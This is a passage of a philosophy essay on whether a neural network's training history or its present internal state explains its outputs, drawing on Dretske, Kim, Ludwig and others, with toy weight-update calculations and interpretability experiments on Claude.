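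In another experiment, Claude read passages in Spanish. The pattern for "Spanish" was present whether the researchers asked Claude to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language Claude named, but Claude still continued the text in fluent Spanish. So a pattern can be present in a network without affecting what the network does next.

The method only covers concepts that a single token can name, and Anthropic's researchers regard the picture it gives as approximate and incomplete. It worked badly for small numbers, perhaps because Claude calculates with them in some other way or because the method's patterns for number words don't match the ones Claude uses. The swap failed on at least 30 percent of the 50 prompts. These failures mean that the researchers' account of the present state is incomplete. They don't support the view that history explains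 the outputs, because the weights and the input determined those outputs too.

These experiments don't require knowing what Claude's training data contained. With the weights and suitable prompts, researchers can establish which internal states affected an answer, what the answer would have been if those states had been different, and whether the same states matter for other tasks. This is especially useful when the training history is secret or unreliable, such as when someone may have planted a hidden behavior in a model. The experiments can't establish why the model developed a "spider" pattern.

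### What researchers mean by "represents"

Researchers usually describe these results in terms of content, and would say that the pattern represents a spider. Goel, Kauvar and Turner write in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* that tracing and steering both rely on a clear sense of what each component represents. Millière and Buckner, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, take three conditions for representation from Harding (2023). An activation represents a feature of the input if it carries information about the feature, the model uses that information in its task, and the activation can misrepresent the feature, so that altering it makes the model treat the input as having a feature the input lacks.

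Researchers can test all three conditions on a finished network, and the small network that Geiger and colleagues specified by hand seems to meet them. Its first two units carry information about whether the first pair of numbers match, the later layers use that information, and setting both units to 0 makes the network treat unequal numbers as equal. On Dretske's account, these units represent nothing in their own right, because no learning recruited them. At most they have a function that their designers gave them, as a fuel gauge does.

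The second condition is easy to skip because finding information in a network is much easier than finding out whether the network uses it. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a simple model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. Someone with good enough instruments might succeed, but the pond would not represent the word.

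In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) show how much a network's representations can differ from its computations. They trained three small transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. For example, 255 in base 16 has a 15 in position 0 and another in position 1. The textbook method is to divide N by B to the power D, drop the fraction, and take the remainder after dividing by B. The networks got 99.83 percent of new combinations of N and B right. At the point in the prompt where the network reads D, a probe could recover N divided by B to the power D with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. This made it look as if the networks were following the textbook method.

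Darade and Thorat then patched what the output positions receive from that point. When the replacement came from a prompt that differed only in N, or only in B, the answer never changed. When the prompts differed only in D, it switched to the other prompt's answer 99.84 percent of the time. The outputs were therefore receiving D from that point and nothing about N or B, although the probe could read off a quantity that depends on all three. The probes also did surprisingly well on the networks with their random starting weights, before any training. That comparison drew on the training history, since it needed the starting weights, but the patching result did not. Darade and Thorat ruled out one route for the textbook method, but they did not fully work out how the networks finally combine N, B and D.

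The third condition is harder to separate from history. To call a patched activation a misrepresentation, we need some standard by which it is wrong. In the digit task the standard comes from arithmetic, and in the spider experiment it comes from what English speakers mean by "spider". The researchers supply the standard in both cases, whereas for Dretske's rat it came from the rat's own learning.

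## The case that the two explanations answer different questions

Anthropic's spider experiment did not explain why Claude had a "spider" pattern. A complete record of Claude's training might show where the pattern came from, but not that someone was about to ask Claude how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Perhaps, then, training history and present state don't compete, because they explain different things.

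Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum (plural explananda) and this proposal the dual explanandum strategy. In Dretske's version, one explanandum is the movement M occurring when it does, and the other is the fact that the internal state C causes M.

The two questions about the coffee prompt require different comparisons. To learn why the model wrote "sugar" just now, we compare this prompt with others the model might have received. To learn why this prompt leads to "sugar" rather than "honey", we compare this model with others that might have received the same prompt. Someone who answers the second question by saying that a user just typed the words has misunderstood it.

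Some other philosophers divide what is being explained into two properties of one action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on mental causation describes. When you hail a cab, the physical state of your brain explains the exact path your arm took, while your belief that a cab was coming explains why you made one of the many movements that count as hailing a cab. Dretske instead separates an event from the process that contains it. His version is easier to apply to a network because nobody has to decide whether the network believes anything.

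### Related distinctions in biology and neuroscience

In *The spine problem*, the philosophers Malanowski and Craver (2014) make a similar distinction when discussing dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on neurons where many signals arrive. An etiological explanation describes what brought something about, as when a tipped lantern explains a fire. A constitutive explanation describes the parts that make something work, as when molecules binding to receptors on the spines explain how a signal passes between neurons. Malanowski and Craver regard the two as aspects of one task, placing a phenomenon among its causes.

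By this standard, the studies that followed induction heads through training offer etiological explanations, and the patching experiments offer constitutive ones. But this distinction doesn't exactly match Dretske's. The prompt and the training both came before the output "sugar", so an etiological explanation of it would include both. A constitutive explanation would describe the components that turned the prompt into the output.

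This mismatch shows that Dretske's second question is ambiguous. "Why does this prompt lead to 'sugar'?" can be about the standing condition (the weights) or the structuring cause (the training that produced them). Someone who thinks that history and present state answer separate questions therefore needs three: what set the process off, what makes the trigger have this effect, and how the system came to be that way.

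Biologists have long separated questions in this way. In 1961 Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate from ultimate causes with the example of a warbler that left New Hampshire one night in late August. The proximate causes included the shorter days and a mass of cold air. The ultimate causes lay in the history of the species, since a bird that eats insects would starve there in winter. Two years later the ethologist Niko Tinbergen listed four questions about any behavior, and fully answering one does not answer the others. The questions, which Potter and Mitchell (2025) repeat in *Beyond Mechanism*, are what the behavior is for, how it evolved, what mechanism causes it, and how it developed during the animal's life.

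Potter and Mitchell want neuroscientists to remember the historical questions. With optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light, researchers can make an animal feed or flee by activating a particular group of cells. Potter and Mitchell classify the activity of those cells as only the triggering cause of the behavior. The same activity would have had another effect, or none, if the rest of the nervous system had been connected differently.

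Potter and Mitchell compare a neuron's firing with a ball breaking a window. The ball delivers the force, but the window would have survived if the glass had been stronger. We usually ignore the strength of the glass because it is an ordinary, stable property of windows. A neuron's connections, however, differ from neuron to neuron and change with experience, and they determine which patterns of incoming signals make the neuron fire. So Potter and Mitchell think neuroscientists can't ignore these connections or the evolution and learning that produced them. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who can steer a network by adding a pattern, without knowing why the network responds to it as it does.

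Potter and Mitchell are right that an explanation without history is an incomplete answer to their very broad question of what causes behavior. But it would be a complete answer for a researcher who asked only which cells start the animal feeding. Potter and Mitchell's examples are better evidence that there are several questions than that any one of them has priority.

In *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions*, Pacherie uses Dretske's distinction to defend the claim that conscious intentions affect what we do. The best-known evidence against this claim comes from Benjamin Libet, who asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to note when they felt the urge. On average they reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, but recordings showed that their brains had begun preparing about 550 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the conscious intention had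 not initiated the movement. Pacherie replies that this is less of a problem if intentions are structuring causes, because a structuring cause need not set off the movement.

She admits that the account is largely undeveloped, because nobody has explained in detail how structuring causes could work flexibly enough for human behavior. This is a serious gap, since Dretske's structuring causes work through learning, whereas people form and abandon intentions within seconds. The distinction fits a trained network better, because training normally ends before anyone uses the network and the weights then stay fixed.

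### Changing the data and changing the weights

Malanowski and Craver recommend testing a causal claim by changing only the supposed cause and seeing whether the effect changes. We can do this with the one-weight network. Training it on three examples with x = 1 and the answer "yes" left w at 1.171 and the output for x = 1 at 0.763.

Suppose we repeat the training with the same starting weight and first two examples, but change the third answer to "no". When the third example arrives, the weight w is 0.878 and the network's output is 0.706. The update for a "no" answer subtracts that output from w, leaving 0.171 when calculated from unrounded figures. The output for x = 1 is then 0.543.

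Now suppose we make the same change to the data, but when training ends we set w back to 1.171 by hand.

| Third training answer | Output if we leave the weight as training left it | Output if we set the weight to 1.171 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| "No" | 0.543 | 0.763 |

The middle column shows the total effect of changing the data, a drop of 0.220. The last column shows that the data have no effect once we hold the weight fixed. In symbols, if T is the training procedure, h and h′ are two histories that differ only in the third answer, and f is the network's calculation:

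total effect = f(T(h′), x) − f(T(h), x)

effect with the weight held at w = f(w, x) − f(w, x) = 0

The second line is the screening-off argument in another form. The data still affected the network's behavior, even if the whole effect ran through the weights. Similarly, someone who poisons a well makes the drinkers ill through the water, even though the poisoning would make no difference to their health if the contents of the water were held fixed.

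The two kinds of intervention therefore test different claims. Editing a weight shows what that weight contributes to the present calculation, while retraining on altered data shows what the data contributed to the network. Retraining may change almost every weight in a large model, so it doesn't identify the weights responsible for a change in the output. Editing the weights doesn't identify the data that produced them.

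When we retrain, we also have to hold fixed the parts of the history we aren't testing. If the second run began from a different random starting weight, the comparison would mix the effect of the answer with the effect of the start. The position of the altered example matters too. Changing the first answer to "no" has a smaller effect than changing the third, because the two later "yes" answers partly make up for it. The weight goes to −0.500, then 0.122, then 0.592, and the output is 0.644, compared with 0.543 when we change the third answer.

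These experiments give the historical explanation a definite meaning. The third answer helps explain the output 0.763 in the sense that a different third answer, with the rest of the history unchanged, would have led to a different output for the same input. This is compatible with the fact that w = 1.171 and x = 1 are enough to produce 0.763.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued for many years that two complete explanations of one event can't coexist so easily. Vicente (2002), in *The Dual Explanandum Strategy*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

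1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. (Philosophers call this the causal closure of the physical.)
2. Mental events cause changes in the physical world.
3. No event has two complete and independent causes, except in cases of overdetermination.
4. Mental and physical causes do not overdetermine what we do.
5. Therefore, mental events are physical events.

Someone who rejects the conclusion but keeps premises 1, 3 and 4 has to give up premise 2. If Clyde's belief that the queen has entered is something over and above the state of his brain, then his nerve signals exclude it as a cause of his standing up.

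An effect is overdetermined when each of two causes would have been enough to produce it. Kim's examples, collected in Beakley's *Kim on Causal Exclusion* (2002), include a man shot by two assassins at once and a fire started by both faulty wiring and lightning. Beakley concludes that by a "complete" cause Kim usually means a sufficient one. He also notes that Kim accepts overdetermination in such cases, so Kim can only be objecting to systematic overdetermination. If beliefs caused actions separately from brain states, every action would have two sufficient causes, whereas fires seldom do.

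Defenders of closure usually appeal to the success of physics. Physicists have explained many events without needing to mention a mental one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a similar argument from the study of the nervous system. Some philosophers would rather give up closure. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that we constantly cite mental causes in ordinary and scientific explanations, and that we should reject an abstract principle that conflicts with those explanations.

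The dual explanandum strategy seems to avoid the argument without denying any premise about physics. Under Premise 3, one event cannot have two independent causes. If nerve signals explain why Clyde's legs move, and his reasons explain why such signals lead to standing up, then there are two things to explain, and each can have one complete explanation.

Kim replied by applying the argument again to the second explanandum. *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior*, first published in 1991, treats Dretske's problem as part of the general problem of how mental events can cause physical ones. The connection between C and M is physical. It formed when certain brain cells changed, and by premise 1 those changes had sufficient physical causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Kim's objection as a dilemma. If the connection has an irreducibly mental origin, something nonphysical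 has changed the brain and closure is false. If it doesn't, the connection's physical causes leave nothing for the mental cause to explain, and the original problem returns.

Ludwig makes the same point more directly, arguing that neurophysiology can identify structuring causes as readily as triggering ones. A scientist could describe every change in the rat's brain during training without mentioning that C indicated the light. So even if the two questions are different, both could have physiological answers.

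Vicente shows that this difficulty also affects other versions of the strategy. Suppose your belief causes you to hail a cab, while your brain state causes only the movement of your arm. Whenever someone hails a cab, some physical state of affairs, including the movement and its surroundings, is presumably enough to make the action a hailing. Your belief can then bring about the hailing only by bringing about that physical state of affairs, which already has a physical cause. To avoid this conclusion, a defender would have to hold that the physical facts don't settle whether anyone hailed a cab, which is hard to accept.

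One answer is that this sort of double causation is harmless because the two causal lines, unlike the two assassins, depend on each other, so there is no coincidence to explain. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, find none of the standard versions of this answer entirely successful. But they also think Kim can keep his principle only by giving up his criticism of philosophers who hold that the mind depends on physical states without being reducible to them.

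Others attack the principle itself. *Mechanism and purpose* argues that explaining something by its mechanism and explaining it by its goal are each complete, and that replacing one with the other loses something. In *Mental causation and the paradoxes of explanation*, the philosopher Karsten Stueber holds that the success of psychological explanations helps against Kim only if those explanations have their own explananda. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanatory Epiphenomenalism* points out that, even then, one would still have to show that they are causal explanations.

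### Dretske's answer

Dretske responded to his critics in 1991 by narrowing his aim. According to Ludwig, he acknowledged that he had conflated two problems in *Explaining Behavior*. The first, Kim's, was how a mental cause can have a role when a physical cause is already sufficient. The second was how the content of a state can matter to behavior when that content depends on relations to things outside the head, such as the rat's relation to the light. Dretske agreed that his account mainly answered the second.

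On this reading, the first half of Kim's dilemma isn't a problem for Dretske. Vicente notes that one can read him as holding that mental properties are physical, although they are relations between the animal and its surroundings rather than features of its brain alone. The light, the retina and state C are all physical, and so is the dependence of C on the light. If that dependence helped to shape the rat's brain, nothing nonphysical interfered with the brain.

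While the rat is learning, a connection between two of its brain cells can respond only to what happens at that connection, so it seems to make no difference whether a light or something else produced the signals arriving there. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry suggests that Dretske might reply that if C had not depended on the light, food would not have followed C so regularly, and the connection would not have formed. This reply works if making this kind of difference is enough to be a cause, but someone who thinks a cause has to act directly on its effect will reject it.

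Ludwig objects that the narrower aim doesn't fit the book. Dretske had recommended a historical account of content largely because it let reasons explain behavior alongside nerve signals. If the book was not about the conflict between these explanations, Ludwig thinks, it gives no reason to suppose that content depends on relations to the outside world. This is a fair complaint about the order of Dretske's argument, but other philosophers have argued on independent grounds that content depends on such relations, so the narrower claim could still be true.

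Ludwig's own solution is to treat the two levels of explanation as compatible. The solidity of his desk explains why his computer does not sink through it, and so do the electrical forces between the surfaces of the desk and the computer. Both explanations hold because the small-scale structure of the desk explains its solidity. Ludwig thinks reasons should be related to the nervous system in a similar way, though he leaves the exact relation open.

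### Exclusion when training is a computation

Computer chips train a network by doing arithmetic. Each change to a weight has a sufficient physical cause in the electrical states of the chips that store the old weights, the examples and the program, so Kim's first premise holds here as plainly as anywhere. The finished weights and the prompt are already enough to produce an output, which might seem to imply that the training can't help to explain it.

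That would misapply the argument. Training is a series of physical events, so premise 1 doesn't count against it. It also isn't independent of the weights in the sense premise 3 requires, because training and the finished weights are successive links in one causal chain, unlike the two assassins, who act through separate chains. A rule that let later links exclude earlier ones would also exclude the prompt, as with screening off.

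The exclusion argument does threaten any description of a network in terms more general than the numbers on the chips. Philosophers have noticed that it applies beyond minds to every property that different physical arrangements can realize, including those that biologists and geologists use in their explanations. "Induction head" is such a property, since different components in different models can do the same job, and so is "the pattern for 'spider'". If the argument rules out explaining an output by saying that the training text often paired coffee with sugar, it also rules out explaining an output by saying that the spider pattern was active. Anyone who uses it to favor explanations from a network's present state over explanations from its training history would lose most of what interpretability researchers have discovered about the present state.

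Potter and Mitchell think that noise in neurons leaves room for larger patterns in the brain to make a difference, because the microscopic details at one moment do not fully determine what happens next. They call this room causal slack. A network has none, because the weights and the input fix every probability, and the random draw that follows is the same kind of draw whatever the activations represent.

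Their second consideration does carry over, because many changes to the details would not have changed the result. The model would probably still have favored "sugar" after the coffee prompt if its training set had contained other sentences about coffee and sugar, in another order, but probably not if it had contained none. The pairing of the two words therefore answers the question of what made the difference better than a list of every number in the file does. The pairing is also nothing beyond the contents of the file, just as the solidity of Ludwig's desk is nothing beyond the arrangement of its parts.

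Dretske's idea of recruitment makes a stronger claim, that a state gains control over an output because of what it indicates. We can look for that "because" in the arithmetic. Let x now be the value of a unit inside a network, with 1 meaning that the unit is active, and let w be the weight that connects the unit to the output. The two update rules for "yes" and "no" combine into one, in which the answer is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

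new w = old w + (answer − output) × x

If the unit is inactive, x is 0 and the weight doesn't change. Suppose the unit is active on four examples in each of two runs. In the first run the correct answer is "yes" every time, so the unit's activity indicates "yes". In the second the answers alternate between "yes" and "no", so its activity indicates neither.

| Run | w after example 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
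|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.500 | 0.878 | 1.171 | 1.408 |
| "Yes", "no", "yes", "no" | 0.500 | −0.122 | 0.408 | −0.193 |

The unit gains control over the output only in the first run, and the runs differ only in whether its activity reliably goes with the answer "yes". So the weight grew because of what the unit indicated, and we can check this by changing the data.

Kim could reply that no single update involves indication. Each update uses the answer, the output and the value of x on one example, which together determine the next weight. The reliable connection exists only across the four examples. If it were something more than the four updates and the facts that entered into them, they would leave it no causal role. If it is simply a pattern in them, it doesn't compete with them as a cause. There is little reason to insist that the connection in a network is something more,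 and treating it as a pattern is compatible with Kim's conclusion that mental causes have to be physical.

This only partly settles the case of a language model and coffee. The unit in the example indicates the correct answer, which is already in the training data. People who take sugar in their coffee are outside the data, and the updates depend on them only through the text they and others have written. If a random generator had happened to produce exactly the same text, training would have produced exactly the same weights. In the actual case, though, different habits would probably have led to different text, and therefore to different weights. By the same test that showed that the training data affected the output, those habits affected it too, indirectly through the text.

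## Whether content does any work once learning is over

If people's coffee habits helped to shape a language model's weights, we might say that some state inside the model represents sweetened coffee, and that the model writes "sugar" partly because of what this state represents. The second claim is harder to defend, because a critic can agree that training explains why a prompt about coffee leads to "sugar" and still deny that the state's content is part of the explanation.

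Dretske could not have accepted this. In a 1989 paper that *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes, he wrote that he failed to see why beliefs and desires would be worth having if they were not causally relevant to behavior. He also wrote that we can reject "at the outset" any theory of meaning on which having meaning is not causally relevant. But he knew that meaning often makes no difference. When a soprano's high notes shatter a glass, the meaning of her words is irrelevant, since the same notes without words would shatter it too.

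The philosopher Terence Horgan helped to clarify what Dretske had to show, and Ludwig credits him with naming Kim's exclusion argument, as it applies to beliefs and desires, the "explanatory exclusion of psychology." Dretske told his critics that he was mainly addressing a different problem, how C's past relation to lights could matter to a paw that moves now, so they can fairly ask whether he solved it.

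### Which came first

As Stich tells the story of the rat, C becomes a representation of the light only after conditioning has made it cause bar-pressing. Ludwig's main objection rests on this order:

1. C represents the light only if learning gave C control over a movement because C indicated the light.
2. So by the time C represents the light, C already causes pressing.
3. Whatever explains why C came to cause pressing must have been there before C did so.
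4. So C's representing the light cannot explain why C causes pressing.
5. What does explain it is that C indicated the light during training.

Dretske distinguishes indicating from representing. Suppose a firm makes a clerk its treasurer because she keeps accurate accounts. Her accurate accounts can explain why the firm chose her, but her being treasurer can't.

The first step is just Dretske's definition. The second looks open to challenge, because the rat learns gradually. After a few rewarded presses, C has a little control over pressing, and it has that control because it indicated the light. Perhaps C already has a little content, which could help explain why its control keeps growing.

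We can test this idea on the network unit whose activity always went with the answer "yes". Its weight rose from 0 to 0.500 on the first example and to 0.878 on the second. If we instead set the weight to 0.500 by hand in an untrained copy of the network, the unit has no learning history and so, for Dretske, no content. The second example also moves this weight to 0.878, because each update depends only on the current weight, the unit's value and the correct answer. So even if the first example gave the unit some content, that content made no difference to the second update.

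The third step does not rule out that C's content explains links formed after C acquired that content. Suppose an experimenter trains the rat to press the bar when the light is on, and a month later trains it to pull a chain when the light is on. When the second training begins, C already represents the light, so its content existed before C had any control over chain-pulling. Ludwig's point about order applies only to the link to bar-pressing, through which C got its content.

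The content still seems to add little. If we give the unit a second connection, to a second output, and train it on four examples with the answer "yes", the new weight reaches 1.408 whatever the first weight is, even if the first weight is 0 and the unit has never had any content. The unit's activity has to go with the right answer, but it doesn't matter whether learning had used the unit before.

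In a larger network, an earlier use can matter in another way, because training also adjusts the weights that lead into a unit. If an early task made a unit a more accurate indicator, a better indicator will be available for a later task. The attention heads that mark each token with its predecessor might be an example, if they were already useful before induction heads began to use them. The function that a state acquired in one episode of learning would then help explain its role in the next, but only by making the state a more accurate indicator.

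### Ludwig's dilemma

Ludwig thinks the order of events is a symptom of a deeper fault in Dretske's definition. To find it, he takes the explanation that Dretske wants to give:

C causes pressing because C represents the light.

He then replaces "C represents the light" with what Dretske says it means. With "recruited" spelled out, the result is roughly:

C causes pressing because (C causes some movement because C indicated the light).

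The part in parentheses is a fact about what explains what. Write B for "C causes some movement" and D for "C indicated the light". Whatever explains why C causes pressing, Ludwig argues, also explains why C causes some movement, since pressing is a movement. So Dretske is committed to:

B because (B because D).

The fact that D explains B can explain B only if D does explain B. But if D explains B, then that fact is not what explains B. If someone asks why the ice melted, we can say that the sun came out. It would be absurd to say that the ice melted because it melted because the sun came out.

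Dretske could avoid the absurdity by simplifying the definition, so that C represents the light if and only if C indicated the light. Content would then be the kind of fact that can explain why C causes pressing. But nearly everything that has lasted for a while has indicated something, so nearly everything would have content, including tree rings. So either a state's content can't explain what the state does, or almost everything has content.

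Ludwig infers that what explains pressing also explains movement in general, but the rule behind this inference has exceptions. For example, a man with his right arm in a cast opens a door with his left hand. The cast explains why he used his left hand but not why he opened the door, although anyone who opens a door with his left hand opens a door. This weakens the proof but doesn't help Dretske much, because the part in parentheses doesn't mention pressing, so it is a poor explanation of why C leads to pressing in particular.

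Ludwig also claims that facts about what explains what never explain anything themselves, which is too strong. An insurer may pay for a house because lightning caused it to burn down, but would have refused if the owner had started the fire. The lightning strike doesn't explain the payment unless we add that it caused the fire. However, the payment is a different event from the fire, whereas Ludwig's formula has the same fact at both ends.

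It has the same fact at both ends because of how Ludwig treats time. "C was recruited" is about the past. Ludwig changes it to "C came to cause and now causes" a movement, because he wants the explanation to entail what it explains. Causal explanations rarely do that. A spark can explain a fire without entailing it, since there might have been no oxygen. If we drop the requirement, we can put the dates back:

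C causes pressing today because, during training, C came to cause pressing because C indicated the light.

This is not absurd. We explain a thermostat's wiring in a similar way when we say that the wire runs to the furnace because an electrician connected it there, and that the electrician did so because the owner wanted heat. So Dretske can escape the first half of the dilemma, but he gets less than he wanted. On this explanation, the link exists today because it formed and lasted, and it formed because of what C indicated at the time. C's content summarizes this history and adds no further cause.

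### Indication or coincidence

Dretske's critics can also doubt that indication is a structuring cause. Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, first argue that Dretske's view would force him to distinguish meanings much more finely than anyone ordinarily does. They then argue, in agreement with Ludwig, that even these finely divided meanings are not the structuring causes, because facts about information (what C indicated) are better candidates. Finally, they argue that these facts are not the structuring causes either, and that the behavior was shaped by the bare fact that certain things occurred together.

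The last step depends on how much Dretske requires for indication. On his account, C indicates the light only if, given C and normal background conditions, the probability that the light is on is 1. It is not enough for C and the light to have occurred together on every occasion so far.

The arithmetic of the network unit supports this. Suppose the unit is active on four examples and someone decides each correct answer by tossing a coin, with heads for "yes". The unit's activity then indicates nothing about the answer. But one time in sixteen, all four tosses will come up heads, and the weight will rise to 1.408, as it does when the unit is a perfect indicator. In both cases the network will then answer "yes" with probability 0.803 whenever the unit is active. The four pairings of activity and answer have the same effect on training whether or not they arose by chance.

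Hofmann and Schulte are right about the individual updates. But the perfect indicator explains why all four answers were "yes", and the lucky coin doesn't. If we repeat the training with new examples, the perfect indicator gets a weight of 1.408 every time, while the coin gets a lower weight in fifteen runs out of sixteen. Luck becomes less plausible as training gets longer, since the chance of twenty heads in twenty examples is about one in a million. So what C indicated is still part of the weight's history, one step further back than the pairings. For a network trained on billions of tokens, a strong and stable connection between a unit and some feature of the text is very unlikely to be an accident.

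This preserves an explanatory role for indication but does not restore one to content, which on Dretske's account arises only after the connection has formed.

### Content as a pointer

In reply to an earlier version of Ludwig's paper, presented at a 1991 meeting of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology, Dretske suggested that even if content is not a causally relevant feature of the structuring cause, it can still be relevant to the explanation because it points to the features that are causally relevant.

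We often use pointers of this kind. Someone may explain that a man ties excellent knots because he is a retired sailor. Being retired doesn't help him tie them, since he could tie the same knots on the last day of his career. He learned to tie them during his years at sea. The explanation is still good, because a retired sailor must have spent years at sea, so the listener knows where to look for the cause.

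Ludwig finds the reply implausible, and asks why we shouldn't cite past indication directly if content's only role is to direct us to it. A reasonable answer is that saying C represents the light tells us which of the facts C indicated mattered. During the rat's training, C indicated many things, for instance that the rat's eyes were open, and most of them had nothing to do with C's getting control over pressing. Mentioning content also lets us explain the behavior of an animal or person whose past we don't know in any detail.

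Ludwig's other, more serious complaint is that, on this reply, reasons are neither structuring causes nor causally relevant to behavior, whereas Dretske's project was to show how they could be. By the standard Dretske set in 1989, we can reject at the outset a theory of meaning with this result.

One could decide that the standard was wrong. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* argues that a reason can be relevant to explaining an action without being a cause of it. Bij de Weg imagines that he is leaving to help a friend when his wife asks him to post a letter. If a judge later asked why he had posted it, he would mention that he had been on his way to his friend. In Dretske's terms, his wife's request and his wish to do her a favor caused him to post the letter, and the trip merely makes his action easier to understand. The example is not quite convincing, because his wife would not have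 asked him if he had not been leaving, so the trip looks like an earlier cause. Still, an explanation can be informative without naming the cause directly. The pointer reply explains well why we talk about content, but it establishes less than Dretske had hoped to prove.

### If the content had been missing

Another argument is that content may matter simply because C would not have caused pressing if C had not represented the light.

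Whether this is true depends on how we imagine C without its content. Brendan Lalor's *It Is What You Think* describes the common worry that a mental event would have had the same effects without its content, as long as its neurological properties were intact. A rat that came into being with the trained rat's brain but no past, like Ludwig's five-minute person, would press the bar although its C represented nothing. But rats don't come into being that way. Ordinarily, if C doesn't represent the light, it is because the rat was never trained, and then C would not cause pressing.

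So the behavior depends on the content in a natural sense, but this kind of dependence is not always causation. If Anna had not become a widow last Tuesday, her husband would not have died, at least on one natural way of imagining the alternative. Her becoming a widow did not cause his death, because becoming a widow consists partly in his dying. Similarly, C's representing the light consists partly in C's having gained control over a movement, so we should expect the content and the control to go together whether or not one produces the other.

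The philosopher Colin Allen proposed a subtler version in 1995. He granted that a single brain state might have its usual effects without its content, but denied that it would if every state of that type lacked content. Barrera's *In Search of Intentional Causation* (1996) explains the argument with twenty-dollar bills. A perfect counterfeit, like the fake quarter in Gus's vending machine, works as well as a real bill. But if counterfeits flooded the market, every twenty-dollar bill would be worth less, even though the bills themselves hadn't physically changed. Most bills must be genuine for any of them to work, and Allen thought that, similarly, enough brain states must have content for any of them to have their usual effects.

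Barrera objects that the comparison assumes what Allen needs to prove. We know that some bills are genuine, but whether any brain state has content that could matter is in dispute. He also thinks that brain states that refer to something only by accident do not undermine the general use of such states. Finally, he objects that Allen wrongly expects his opponents to show that content has no causal role, when its defenders should have to show that it has one. This last objection is the weakest, since each side could as easily demand proof from the other.

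The comparison has a more specific weakness when applied to learning, because the value of a bill depends on what other bills are like now, while a trained network's weights depend on what happened during training. If counterfeits flooded the market tomorrow, shopkeepers would become suspicious tomorrow. But if a unit that went with "yes" in every training example never did so again, the network would still answer "yes" whenever the unit was active, until someone retrained it. (A rat would gradually stop pressing, because it is still learning.) Allen's argument does bring out something true about the training period, when one odd example makes little difference but a whole set would prevent the link from forming. That is again a reason to think that what a state indicated matters.

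Lalor has a different objection, to both Dretske and Allen. He thinks they concede too much when they allow that the brain's own properties are enough to produce behavior. Suppose that Theo wants charcoal briquets, though he doesn't know what they are made of and couldn't recognize one. He looks up a dealer, who sells him the right thing. Lalor argues that Theo's behavior is a search for briquets partly because of the dealer and the rest of the community that uses the word. If we describe behavior in terms of what it aims at, content can help produce it now, without our having to appeal to the past.

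This is persuasive about how we describe what Theo does, but it helps less in explaining any particular movement. Each time Theo turns a page or speaks to the dealer, his brain and what reaches his senses are enough to produce the movement. Lalor agrees that all the mechanisms involved are physical and interact in the usual ways. He disagrees with Dretske largely about whether what needs explaining is the movement or the search.

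Baker examined Dretske's account in *Dretske on the explanatory role of belief* (1991). In her later book *Explaining Attitudes*, she rejected an assumption that all of these arguments share, which she called the Standard View, that beliefs are, or are made up of, particular brain states. Von Eckardt and Poland (2000), in *In Defense of the Standard View*, describe her alternative, on which a person has a belief if and only if certain counterfactuals about what that person would do in certain circumstances are true. *How beliefs explain*, a chapter of *Explaining Attitudes*, argues that the usual metaphysical restrictions on what can causally explain would also rule out many successful explanations outside psychology, so Baker proposed her own test for causal explanation.

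If Baker is right, Ludwig's question about C does not arise for beliefs, because no state C is the belief. This might work for a rat or a person, but it helps less with networks, where researchers identify particular internal states, say what they represent, and change them to see what happens.

### What remains of "because it represents X"

The philosopher William Ramsey argued that states which merely detect or indicate something are only causal relays. A thermostat's metal strip bends as the temperature changes and switches on the heater, and adding that the strip represents the temperature seems to explain nothing more. The argument applies especially well to networks, where a unit could be the same sort of relay, turned on by some inputs and acting on later layers.

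In *Representation and Mental Representation*, Rupert replies to Ramsey that this kind of reasoning proves too much. Electrostatic forces are at work everywhere in nature, including when cells copy DNA, yet nobody concludes that "nucleic acid" is an empty term in biology. Rupert looks to the larger system in which the common ingredient plays its part. On his view, an indicator becomes a mental representation when it belongs to a system that produces intelligent behavior, guides that behavior partly through its connection with what it indicates, and plays this role because of processes distinctive of cognition. One of his examples of such a process is backpropagation, the method developers use to work out how each weight in a network should change to reduce the error.

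Rupert argues that content can help explain behavior even if it didn't cause the link between an internal state and that behavior. Suppose a person has an internal unit that varies with the presence of her acquaintance John and makes her say "Hi, John" when he comes in. One day she says it to a stranger, Tom. A scientist who assumes the unit represents John will probably predict her future behavior better than one who assumes it represents "John or Tom", and can also say that she made a mistake. The "John or Tom" assumption fits everything she has done so far, but Rupert compares it with overfitting, in which a model matches its existing data so closely that it does badly on new data.

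Applied to Anthropic's study of Claude, this can give a fairly exact meaning to the claim that Claude answered 8 because an internal pattern represented a spider. Part of the claim is that the pattern made a difference to the answer, which the swap with "ant" directly supports. This part would be just as true in a network whose weights someone had set by hand. Another part, about training, is that the pattern was correlated with talk of spiders in the text and that later layers came to use it as they do for that reason. Retraining on altered text would test this part, but the swap doesn't. Saying that the pattern represents a spider also supports predictions, for example that the same pattern will matter when someone asks how many eyes the animal has.

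If Ludwig and his allies are right, we also have to give up the claim that the pattern's being about spiders itself pushed the answer towards 8, in addition to the present activation and the past pairings. No step in the arithmetic of training or running the network could include this extra influence.

The historical part is also only as precise as the training data. Suppose a network has two input units, one active when a photograph shows a cow and the other when it shows grass, and must answer "yes" if there is a cow. Each unit has its own weight, starting at 0, and the network sums the weighted inputs before applying the sigmoid function. We train it with the earlier update rule on three photographs, all of cows standing on grass. The two weights receive the same corrections and both end at 0.946.

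| Photograph | Probability of "yes" after three cows on grass | After one more example, grass without a cow, answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Cow, no grass | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Grass, no cow | 0.720 | 0.556 |

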